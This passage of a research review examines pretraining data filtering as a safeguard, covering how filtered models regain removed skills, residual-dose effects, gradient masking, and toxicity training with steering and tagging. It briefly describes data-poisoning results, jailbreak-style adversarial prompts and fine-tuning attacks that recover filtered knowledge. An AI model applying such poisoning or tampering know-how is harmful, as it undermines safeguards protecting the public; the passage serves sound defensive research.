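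The filtered 7B model closed half of its Rust gap after 9.4 million tokens of ordinary mixed text, of which only about 21,000 were Rust. The unfiltered model needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy, so the filtered model used 2.1 per cent as many. But the filtered model had already read about 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter let through. Counting those, it used 28 per cent as many Rust tokens as the unfiltered model, a much smaller difference.

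The filtered model also regained the ability to write working code much more slowly than it regained vocabulary. When the unfiltered text came back, 18 per cent of its Rust functions compiled, against 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. After 40 million tokens it had closed three quarters of the gap in term accuracy, but its compile rate was still only 20 per cent after 126 million tokens and 37 per cent after 500 million. The unfiltered model passed the tests on only about 7 per cent of its attempts, so it is a weak baseline for judging programming ability. The result still suggests that measuring only next-token prediction can overstate recovery.

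These models are less capable than you would expect from their parameter count. They trained on at most 3.9 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter and less than 1 per cent of what O'Brien and colleagues used for models of similar size.

That difference also complicates a comparison with O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal point out that those tokens equalled only 0.055 per cent of the models' pretraining tokens, while their own Rust model got up to 13 per cent. But their 13 per cent was mixed web text containing about 1.1 million Rust tokens, while the earlier fine-tuning text was all on or near the forget domain. The earlier attack therefore used far more relevant text, so the shares don't explain why O'Brien and colleagues' filter held up better.

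### The two scaling trends in the medical experiments

Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text harms larger models more, and that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to undo the harm. The chess results suggest an explanation for both findings. Larger models reach a lower background loss, where corpus support is smaller, so filtering leaves a wider deficit. Their general progress also puts them further past the point at which the skill takes little training to learn once its examples return.

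The explanation is qualitative, since Marosi and Antal did not fit their formula to the medical models. It also fits the first trend better than the second. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining, so a constant amount of fine-tuning becomes a smaller share of pretraining as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's similar models, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell only slightly with size while pretraining grew ninefold, so most of the drop in share comes from the longer pretraining. The chess measure avoids this problem because the number of tokens needed to train a chess model from scratch barely changes with size.

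Another difference is that the chess models had to reach a fixed level, whereas the medical models had to match an unfiltered model, which also improves with size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) gave models of every size the same amount of pretraining and found that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with model size.

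The document-filtering runs do not show the second trend either. Across 12 models of 20 to 300 million parameters, the share of subject tokens needed to close half the gap stayed at around 5 per cent, with no detectable effect of model size or logit distance. The strong tenfold relation comes from skills that can be judged from a single token, such as making a legal move or choosing the right form of a verb. Medicine and programming require thousands of such skills and the ability to combine them, and a filter also removes the surrounding text from which a model would have learned how they fit together.

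The study is a preprint from November 2026, and no other group has replicated it. Its chess results come from many runs, but the Rust model, the models trained on games without a check, and the smaller document-filtering runs each have a single seed.

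## What happens when some documents slip past the filter

Marosi and Antal could set the exact fraction of examples of a chess skill to keep in the training data, because a program can find every check in a game. A developer filtering web text can adjust the threshold to make the filter stricter or looser, but rarely knows how much target text remains or how much a model will learn from it. Measuring the effect of strictness means training a separate model at each level of strictness.

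Papers state the dose in different units. Most give the share of the corpus removed, because it is easy to count. The residual share is the fraction of the target text that stays in the corpus, and researchers can only estimate it from a labelled sample. The number of remaining target documents is the residual share multiplied by the number of targets in the unfiltered corpus, so it grows with the corpus even if the filter stays the same.

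### One classifier, three thresholds

Glarou and Jaggi considered three thresholds for their medical classifier: the high-recall one they filtered with, the one with the best F1, which they rejected, and a high-precision one for choosing suppression documents. The table applies their figures to a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, of which 10,000 are targets.

| Threshold set for | Recall | Precision | Documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Targets left |
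|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 99% | 45% | 22,000 | 12,100 | 100 |
| Best F1 | 85% | 72% | 11,800 | 3,300 | 1,500 |
| High precision | 51% | 94% | 5,400 | 300 | 4,900 |

*The 72 per cent follows from an F1 of 0.78 and a recall of 85 per cent.*

The high-recall filter removes 2.2 per cent of the corpus and the best-F1 filter removes 1.2 per cent, but the best-F1 filter leaves 15 times as many targets. To remove the extra 1,400 targets, the high-recall filter also removes 8,800 more harmless documents, or about six for each target. Glarou and Jaggi can't say whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because they trained their document-filtered models only at the high-recall threshold.

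The example also makes the classifier look more precise than it would be, because precision falls when targets are rarer. By their labels, about one document in eleven in Glarou and Jaggi's corpus was medical, compared with one in a hundred in the invented corpus. Their figures imply that the high-recall threshold wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of harmless documents. At that rate, the filter would remove about 130,000 documents from the invented corpus and leave the same 100 targets.

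The share of targets that a filter misses is uncertain, because researchers measure recall against labels that contain errors. Glarou and Jaggi used a language model to label their documents, and its F1 was 0.89 on 300 documents that they had labelled by hand. If such a labeller overlooks 8 per cent of the true targets and the classifier catches only half of those, a measured recall of 99 per cent would correspond to a true recall of about 95 per cent. About 490 of every 10,000 targets would then remain, instead of 100. A measured miss rate of 1 per cent is reliable only if the labels are wrong less often than that.

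### What wrong labels do to a filter

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of bad labels by adding errors to the output of their token classifier, which already disagreed with the autoencoder labels on 11 per cent of tokens. They flipped a random share of its medical and non-medical labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The effective compute slowdown fell steeply with the first added errors and then levelled off, so small improvements matter most for a classifier that is already good.

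If a classifier flags 15 of every 100 tokens, flipping one decision in ten at random returns 1.5 flagged tokens to training and removes 8.5 unflagged ones. Real classifier errors are less evenly spread. A classifier trained mostly on scientific papers may miss nearly all patient forums, and the model would then learn that part of the subject from coherent text. The experiment doesn't show whether such clustered misses are better or worse than the same number of scattered ones.

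Rathi and Radford compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. The more aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and a large part of everything else, but a big enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. They tested this with loss masking, again in models of up to 521 million parameters. At large enough scale, models trained on more heavily filtered text came closer to the goal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. However, heavier filtering made models of any given size worse on all subjects.

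There are two reasons for caution. The sweep varied the threshold of the best classifier, so the claim that a low threshold makes up for a poor classifier combines two separate experiments. The argument also relies on large models learning efficiently from little text, which could help them learn from the leftover medical text too. Suppose an aggressive filter leaves half of the ordinary text and 2 per cent of the medical text. A model that can learn enough history and geography from half the text may also learn a surprising amount of medicine from the 2 per cent. At 521 million parameters, heavy filtering still gave the better trade-off.

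The other remedy is a better classifier. Rathi and Radford set each of their classifiers, whose F1 scores on web text ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, to remove exactly 20 per cent of tokens. The classifiers that were better at identifying medical tokens also made better filters. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite with their weapons classifiers, but they measured F1 on synthetic documents.

Some subjects may have no good token labels to train on. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences as medical, then gave each token the label of its document or sentence. Classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the filters built from them were only marginally weaker, though the gap grew with model size. This probably works because "the" occurs in medical and non-medical documents alike, while "insulin" occurs almost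 only in medical ones, so over millions of tokens the classifier can learn which words indicate medical text.

They also trained a weak classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used it to label new text, and trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger token classifier was better than the weak one, but the larger document classifier was consistently worse than its weak counterpart. The paper does not explain the difference, but the number of examples may be part of the reason. The same collection contained 8.2 million training tokens and only 128,000 documents, so random mistakes can average out far more easily over tokens. A mistake about a whole document also affects everything in it.

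### Confining knowledge to removable weights

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Haiku translate a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, then tried to train a 64-million-parameter model that knew English but not Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could choose what percentage of the Spanish text a filter would miss.

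With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish loss dropped quickly when even a small part of the Spanish text got through. But Spanish made up 718 million of the 1.2 billion tokens, so a filter that misses 1 per cent of it leaves about 7 million tokens, or 1.5 per cent of the filtered corpus. Few safety filters would leave that large a share. A language is probably also easy to learn from the remaining text, because every sentence repeats the same grammar and common words. Loss on other subjects may follow a similar curve, but not necessarily one as steep.

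Shilov and colleagues propose an alternative, selective gradient masking, which trains the model on the unwanted text but confines what it learns from that text to a few weights. The principle is similar to that of the removable parts that Anthropic and AE Studio built. In each layer, the researchers reserve one of 32 attention heads (units that relate words to one another) and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. Text labelled as Spanish updates only the reserved weights. For a quarter of the English text, the researchers switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text, including any Spanish that the labels missed, trains the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

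The method tolerates missed labels because the network learns from the labelled Spanish to process Spanish in the reserved weights, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly strengthens those weights. When the researchers compared the size of the updates, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. The two languages changed the remaining weights by nearly the same amount, so the size of the updates can't be the whole explanation.

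To express leakage as an amount of text, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish. When the labels missed 20 per cent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the masked model did as badly on Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter would have to catch about 99.87 per cent of the Spanish to match that. Leakage, the 965,000 tokens divided by the 144 million, was 0.7 per cent, whereas for a filter it is 100 per cent by definition. The masked model's leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when the labels missed up to 40 per cent of the Spanish, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

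These leakage figures may be too favourable. Deleting weights can push the probabilities of Spanish words to extremes, which raises the loss even if the knowledge remains. The researchers corrected for this in their other comparisons but not here, to keep the comparison across sizes simple.

Masking also made the model worse at English. When the labels missed 1 per cent of the Spanish, the masked model's English loss was about equal to that of a filtered model four fifths of the way through training. When the researchers varied both kinds of classifier error, filtering matched masking on Spanish only if the classifier caught every Spanish story. Masking had its largest advantage when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent of them.

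In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain, and added no artificial errors. Wikipedia's topic labels cover whole articles, so an article labelled as medicine can still contain biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, which held 3.7 per cent of the tokens. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

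| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

*How much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to match each model's loss. A negative figure means it would need more.*

The strict filter removed three more subjects, which raised the biology figure by only one point and did ten times the damage to neighbouring subjects. Masking removed more biology than either filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict one, but it also removed some general knowledge. Both filtered models gained general knowledge because they had the same training budget as the baseline and used more of it on general articles.

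The percentages make the differences in biology look smaller than they are. A figure of 95 per cent means a 20-fold compute slowdown, 96 per cent a 25-fold one and 99 per cent a 100-fold one. The 100-fold figure, like the 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, relies on extending the line below the smallest baseline. Rounding also matters, because any slowdown from 67-fold to 200-fold rounds to 99 per cent.

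Masking was about as hard to undo as filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model's biology loss. This took 92 million biology tokens for the masked and strictly filtered models, 85 million for the weakly filtered one, and 13 million for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. When they compared filtered models that started with similar general ability, masking was as hard to undo as weak filtering.

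One training run can in principle produce two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. With the default settings, though, the model was poor at biology even before the reserved weights were deleted, with a compute figure of 85 per cent. Looser masking reduced this figure to 30 per cent, but the model kept more biology after the deletion, when its figure was 88 per cent, against 95 for the filters. A developer who wants a strong biology model for vetted users would therefore have to accept weaker removal for everyone else.

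### The number of documents or their share

Suppose a developer applies the same filter, with 99 per cent recall, not to the invented million documents but to 410 million, the size of the corpus O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining. The filter still misses 1 per cent of the targets, but the number it misses rises from 100 to 41,000. Keeping that number at 100 would require a recall of 99.998 per cent. So it matters a great deal whether a model's knowledge depends on the number of targets missed or on the share missed.

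In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions, such as where Dante was born, and counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about ten such documents and over 55 per cent of those with about 10,000. People did not find the rarer questions harder, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

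To test for a causal link, the researchers trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus and another on the same corpus after deleting every document they had identified as relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. This is close to a matched pair, but the deletion removed about 30 per cent of the corpus, and the researchers shortened the training instead of replacing the deleted text. The experiment also compares only two doses, all of the identified documents or none of them. The document counts were rough too, since only about 60 per cent of a hand-checked sample had any bearing on the question.

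Their counts are for a single fact, whereas a safety filter covers a subject with thousands of facts. Suppose the 10,000 target documents in the invented corpus cover 500 facts, with 20 documents each, and the filter misses documents at random. If it misses 1,500, 96 per cent of the facts still have at least one document. If it misses 100, only 18 per cent do, and the model has no direct source for the rest. That loss could matter more than the 15-fold difference in documents suggests. If the misses cluster on a few topics, the model could still learn those topics well.

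All the BLOOM models trained on the same corpus, where a fact with twice as many documents also has twice the share, so Kandpal and colleagues can't separate the effect of document count from the effect of share. They did find that larger models learn more from the same documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters.

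Experiments with deliberately planted text give more direct evidence that the number of documents can matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a near-constant number of planted documents could affect models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whatever the size of the corpus. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need more accurate filters. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect, because an attacker writes planted documents to teach one specific behaviour, whereas a leftover virology page is one of many partial sources on a broad subject.

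Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models of different sizes. Their largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, with the same filter, so the amount of medical text that slipped through also grew about 30-fold. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models still widened, so it can't depend only on the number of leftover documents. But a developer worried about misuse cares about what the model can do, and a larger filtered model may have more medical knowledge than a smaller one even if it is further behind its unfiltered baseline.

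### Doses untested in large models

There is no dose-response curve for models above a few billion parameters, only scattered data points. The share of targeted text that got past O'Brien and colleagues' filters is unknown, and Marosi and Antal's 7-billion-parameter Rust experiment tested only one share, 3 per cent. Chen and colleagues tested a range of filter thresholds but did not publish the model's size, so their results can't be assigned to a scale. The experiments that tested many closely spaced shares used models of at most 521 million parameters.

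The most important gap in the evidence is for residual shares between zero and 1 per cent, where a serious safety filter would operate. In Shilov and colleagues' small models, the loss changed quickly at this end of the scale. Larger models learn more from each document, so their loss could change even faster. Measuring loss alone wouldn't fill this gap, because a few documents might supply a key fact without changing the average loss much.

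Nobody has separated the effect of number from that of share for ordinary leftover text either. An experimenter could do so by training models of the same size on two corpora, one ten times as large as the other. The experimenter would filter the larger corpus twice, once to leave the same number of target documents as in the smaller one and once to leave the same share. If only one of the two resulting models knows about as much of the subject as the model trained on the smaller corpus, the quantity matched for that model is the one to control. With an unfiltered baseline for each corpus, this takes five pretraining runs, and more to test several amounts of leftover text. The leftover documents should also be ones that a real filter missed, since a random sample of target documents would include many obvious ones that any reasonable filter would catch.

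## Toxic text added in measured doses

Researchers know the exact dose when they add text to a clean corpus instead of filtering a mixed one. They have done this with toxic text, such as insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people, which many developers filter out so that their models will produce less of it. A model trained on some toxic text can end up less toxic than one trained on almost none, provided the developer corrects it after pretraining.

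### Toxicity filters and the recognition of toxicity

The main earlier evidence comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), in which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on filtered versions of C4, a corpus of English web pages. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, which rates how likely a text is to be toxic, and removed everything above a threshold. One "inverse" filter removed the least toxic documents instead. They then fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on new examples.

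| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (drops scores below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Drops scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Drops scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Drops scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Drops scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

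*Change in per cent against a model trained on all of C4.*

Filtering reduced toxic output far more than it weakened recognition. The larger drop in recognition at the strictest setting came mostly from DynaHate, a test of deliberately difficult examples. Scores on its two hardest rounds fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the other two tests fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not close these gaps.

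Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output, so any kind of toxicity it misses was neither filtered out nor counted. The filtered corpora were also smaller, which they concede may explain the weaker question answering.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on very small models that separates the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of having less text. Removing the 3.39 per cent of sentences that were toxic or hateful reduced the models' social bias and slightly lowered their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. In this experiment, at least, the drop in performance came from having less text.

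### Six doses of 4chan

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output without trying to correct it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked which pretraining corpus gives the least toxic model after the developer has tried to correct its toxic output. They trained models with the architecture of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussions.

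The researchers kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 per cent, from 0 to 25 per cent, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different seeds at each dose.

The models with more toxic text also trained for longer, so they are not matched pairs in the usual sense. The design rules out harm from losing clean text, but the extra training could hide some harm from the toxic text, so Li and colleagues also compared checkpoints that had read the same number of tokens. On MMLU, these scored 31.2 per cent with no toxic text, 32.8 per cent at a dose of 20 per cent and 31.4 per cent at 25 per cent. These scores show no sign of damage, but guessing would score 25 per cent, so the models had little knowledge to lose.

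### Why exposure might make correction easier

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and with too many features for the space, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature,

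*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length one. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also pushes them 0.8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter as large.

To see how entanglement depends on the training data, the researchers trained tiny transformers with four-dimensional activations on sequences from three artificial sources. The data contained 12 features, so the average entanglement had to be at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43, and it was actually around 0.8. When one source supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as its share grew. By analogy, a model trained on a filtered corpus would represent toxicity poorly,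 and any attempt to suppress it would disturb other abilities.

The evidence from the billion-parameter models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained with none (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.18). The toxic-trained model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes. This matters because the correction method changes only the heads with the most accurate probes.

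Higher probe accuracy means that toxicity is easier to detect in the activations, but not that its direction overlaps less with others. Li and colleagues measured this overlap, or entanglement, only in the tiny models. They also compared the probes at a 25 per cent dose of toxic text, while the best correction results came at 10 per cent.

### Toxicity after correction

The main correction method was activation steering, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads while the model writes. Li and colleagues steered the best 30 heads at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text, supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

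The researchers tested the models on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings that had led an older model to write toxic text. The Perspective API rated the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers also used loss on ordinary web text to measure how much each correction reduced general ability.

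| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
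| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

*Lower is better in every column.*

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same correction. Under steering, toxicity fell as the dose increased to 10 per cent, then rose at higher doses but stayed below that of the clean model.

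However, the same strong steering raised the toxic-trained model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. At a loss of 3.23, the toxic-trained model's perplexity on ordinary text was almost 90 per cent higher than that of the uncorrected clean model, so the lowest toxicity scores in the table belong to a badly damaged model. The greater damage fits poorly with the proposed mechanism, because steering along a less entangled direction should do less harm. But the same setting may push one model's activations further than another's.

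Comparing models with similar loss is fairer. The clean model under strong steering had a loss of 2.88, and the toxic-trained model under medium steering had a loss of 2.85. The toxic-trained model scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, so if the steering directions came from the same probes, steering may work better on that test.

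Training on toxic text helps more clearly when the correction is mild. With weak steering, the model trained on toxic text did as well on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean model with medium steering and 12 points better on ToxiGen, with a lower loss. It also had better scores on both tests and a lower loss than clean models after supervised fine-tuning or DPO and models trained on text labelled for toxicity.

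I find the DPO result more persuasive than the steering result because it does not depend on finding a direction in the activations. After DPO, the toxic-trained model's score on RealToxicityPrompts was also less than half the clean model's, with almost no difference in loss. With supervised fine-tuning, the toxic text improved the score by only about two points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method.

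The best dose, 10 per cent, is only a rough estimate. Li and colleagues tested no doses between 5 and 10 or between 10 and 15 per cent, and they chose 10 per cent using the same tests on which they reported the result. With DPO, 15 per cent did about as well. They expect the right dose to vary with the model and the data, and they do not recommend one as high as 25 per cent.

The researchers also tested the models with 200 adversarial prompts designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on both the clean and the toxic-trained model. Strong steering reduced this to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the toxic-trained model, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance.

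### Results since 2025

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment on language models. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) argues for cleaning the corpus instead, by rewriting its toxic passages. This lowered the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18 in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. The result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who also found that cleaner text gives a less toxic model when nobody corrects the model afterwards.

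The closest dose experiment from 2026 is on image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections in which 0 to 9.6 per cent of the images were unsafe, for example showing violence or nudity. With prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, the unsafe share of its output rose from 16.6 to 26.4 per cent, and most of the rise came at doses below 5 per cent. With ordinary prompts, about 1 per cent of the output was unsafe at every dose.

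The researchers also tested whether the number of unsafe examples or their share matters more, a comparison not yet made for language models. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 per cent unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2 per cent in a collection of 1 million. Keeping the share at 1.2 per cent gave similar results at both sizes, so the results depended on the share rather than the number. Every model trained for the same number of steps, whereas developers of language models usually train larger models on more text. This difference is less of a concern because doubling the training at a fixed share of 0.6 per cent barely changed the result.

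Friedrich and colleagues found that the benefit of training an image model on clean data was fragile. The model trained without unsafe images produced 8.7 points more unsafe output after they fine-tuned it on a small set of entirely safe photographs. They did not test whether exposure to unsafe images makes an image model easier to correct.

### A manner of speech and a body of facts

O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat filters worked well, although Li and colleagues' title could be read as an argument against filtering in general. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to remove. A tendency, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, does not require precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact is precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small subset of documents.

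Deleting forum posts makes a model less likely to write a sentence such as "People like her should never be allowed to teach" (an invented example). The model can still write it, because every word is common and it can learn contempt from novels, news reports and court records. Deleting the few documents that state the incubation period of a rare virus, however, leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, because it cannot work out that number by combining common words.

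The results fit this distinction. Li and colleagues' clean model still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, and Friedrich and colleagues' image model produced unsafe images 13.6 per cent of the time even after they removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced the model's score on the biothreat cloze test to chance.

Toxic and harmless text share much of their vocabulary, so toxicity filters also remove harmless text about the people toxic text attacks. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to samples of web text. A widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of the mentions of Western men. Filters that use the Perspective API removed about 0.1 per cent of each.

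Models may also store toxicity differently. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), toxicity is spread across a model's layers, and an unlearning method similar to RMU worked poorly on it. But facts also have clearer linear representations when they appear more often in the training text, according to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). A model trained on a lot of virology text might therefore be easier to steer away from virology, too.

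This matters less for virology because the developer has a different goal. A model has to recognise toxic text to moderate comments or answer questions about the history of racism, so the developer wants it to understand toxicity without producing it. A public chatbot doesn't need to understand how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the developer wants it to remain unable to help even after someone has tampered with it. Steering can't achieve that because it leaves the knowledge in the weights, and circuit breaking had the same weakness in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

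Open-weight models have the same weakness with toxicity. Without steering, Li and colleagues' toxic-trained model is more toxic than the clean one, scoring 46.1 against 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, and anyone with the weights can run it that way. Li and colleagues did not test whether the benefit of DPO survives further fine-tuning. A company that keeps its weights private can leave the correction in place, so it has more to gain from this approach.

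Filtering alone does not reliably stop tampering from bringing out harmful tendencies either. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered harmful text from the training data of 1.7-billion-parameter models and made other changes to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of a filtered model from that study and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

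Researchers disagree about how far the distinction between tendencies and factual knowledge goes. Rathi and Radford expect their filtering results to extend to character traits and misaligned behaviour, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes changes to pretraining data as a strong safeguard against both harmful capabilities and harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues call their own explanation speculative. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) draws a parallel between toxic text and text about AI, although the examples that helped in that study showed AI systems making good choices in high-stakes situations. The biothreat and toxicity studies used different models, filters and tests, and nobody has compared a tendency with a body of facts at the same doses in one family of models.

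## Tagging, rewriting and masking instead of removing

A developer who wants a model to recognise toxic text without writing it has options besides deleting the text or leaving it as it is. Suppose a classifier flags a forum post that calls a group of people vermin.

| Treatment | What the model trains on | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | Recognise such posts only through similar text that the classifier missed |
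| Tag | The whole post, with a marker | Recognise and write such posts, while the marker helps a developer steer away from them |
| Rewrite | A new text, such as a lesson on how such language has led to violence | Explain the subject, with less practice in the original wording |
| Mask | The whole post as input, but not the flagged words as targets | Recognise such posts, with less ability to write them |

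Some researchers also leave the post as it is and insert a comment on it. All of these treatments depend on the same classifier as deletion, so any post the classifier misses enters the training data as ordinary text.

### Filtering against tags

The direct comparison of filtering with tagging goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They pretrained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, avoid revealing personal information such as email addresses, and write Python code that follows the language's style guide. For each task, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the corpus.

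In conditional training, the researchers put a tag before each sentence, "good" if its score was above a threshold and "bad" if it was below. The model trains on all the text and learns which kind follows each tag. When the finished model writes text, the developer starts it off with the "good" tag.

An ordinary model learns a mixture,

P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad),

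and the good tag picks out the first part. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sentences are toxic and the scorer catches 45 of them. A model trained without tags should write toxic sentences about 5 per cent of the time. After a good tag, the rate should be 5 in 955, or about 0.5 per cent, because the five missed sentences carry that tag too.

On average, a toxicity classifier gave the ordinary model's output a 1.4 per cent probability of being toxic, and the conditionally trained model's output 0.11 per cent. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks, but on personal information and code it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off of the five methods tested, although the model trained on filtered data was better at writing working code.

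The comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage in two ways. The filter removed whole documents based on their average score, while the tags marked single sentences. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), calls this mismatch unfortunate. The filtered models were also trained repeatedly on the remaining documents to reach the same number of tokens, so repetition may account for some of their lost ability.

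Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the tags only for the last half or the last tenth of the training tokens, after ordinary training. On personal information, the average misalignment score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the last half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. They then had another language model search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour. The conditionally trained models resisted much better than ordinary ones, but their scores were still rising after ten rounds of the search. The search could only change the prompts, whereas someone who holds the weights can also replace the good tag with the bad one, and the model has learned what kind of text usually follows the bad tag.

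A tag can also carry information unrelated to harm. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web domain before each document for the first 90 per cent of pretraining and left the domains out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average over ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing each domain with a random string worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source. Without the final untagged stage, the model did worse than an ordinary one when prompted without a domain.

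Starting the output with Wikipedia's address made the text several times less toxic than the ordinary model's. The association therefore survived the final 16 billion untagged tokens. This is useful for steering, but it also suggests that a developer can't count on a short untagged stage to erase what the model learned from a tag.

### The ablation in Safety Pretraining

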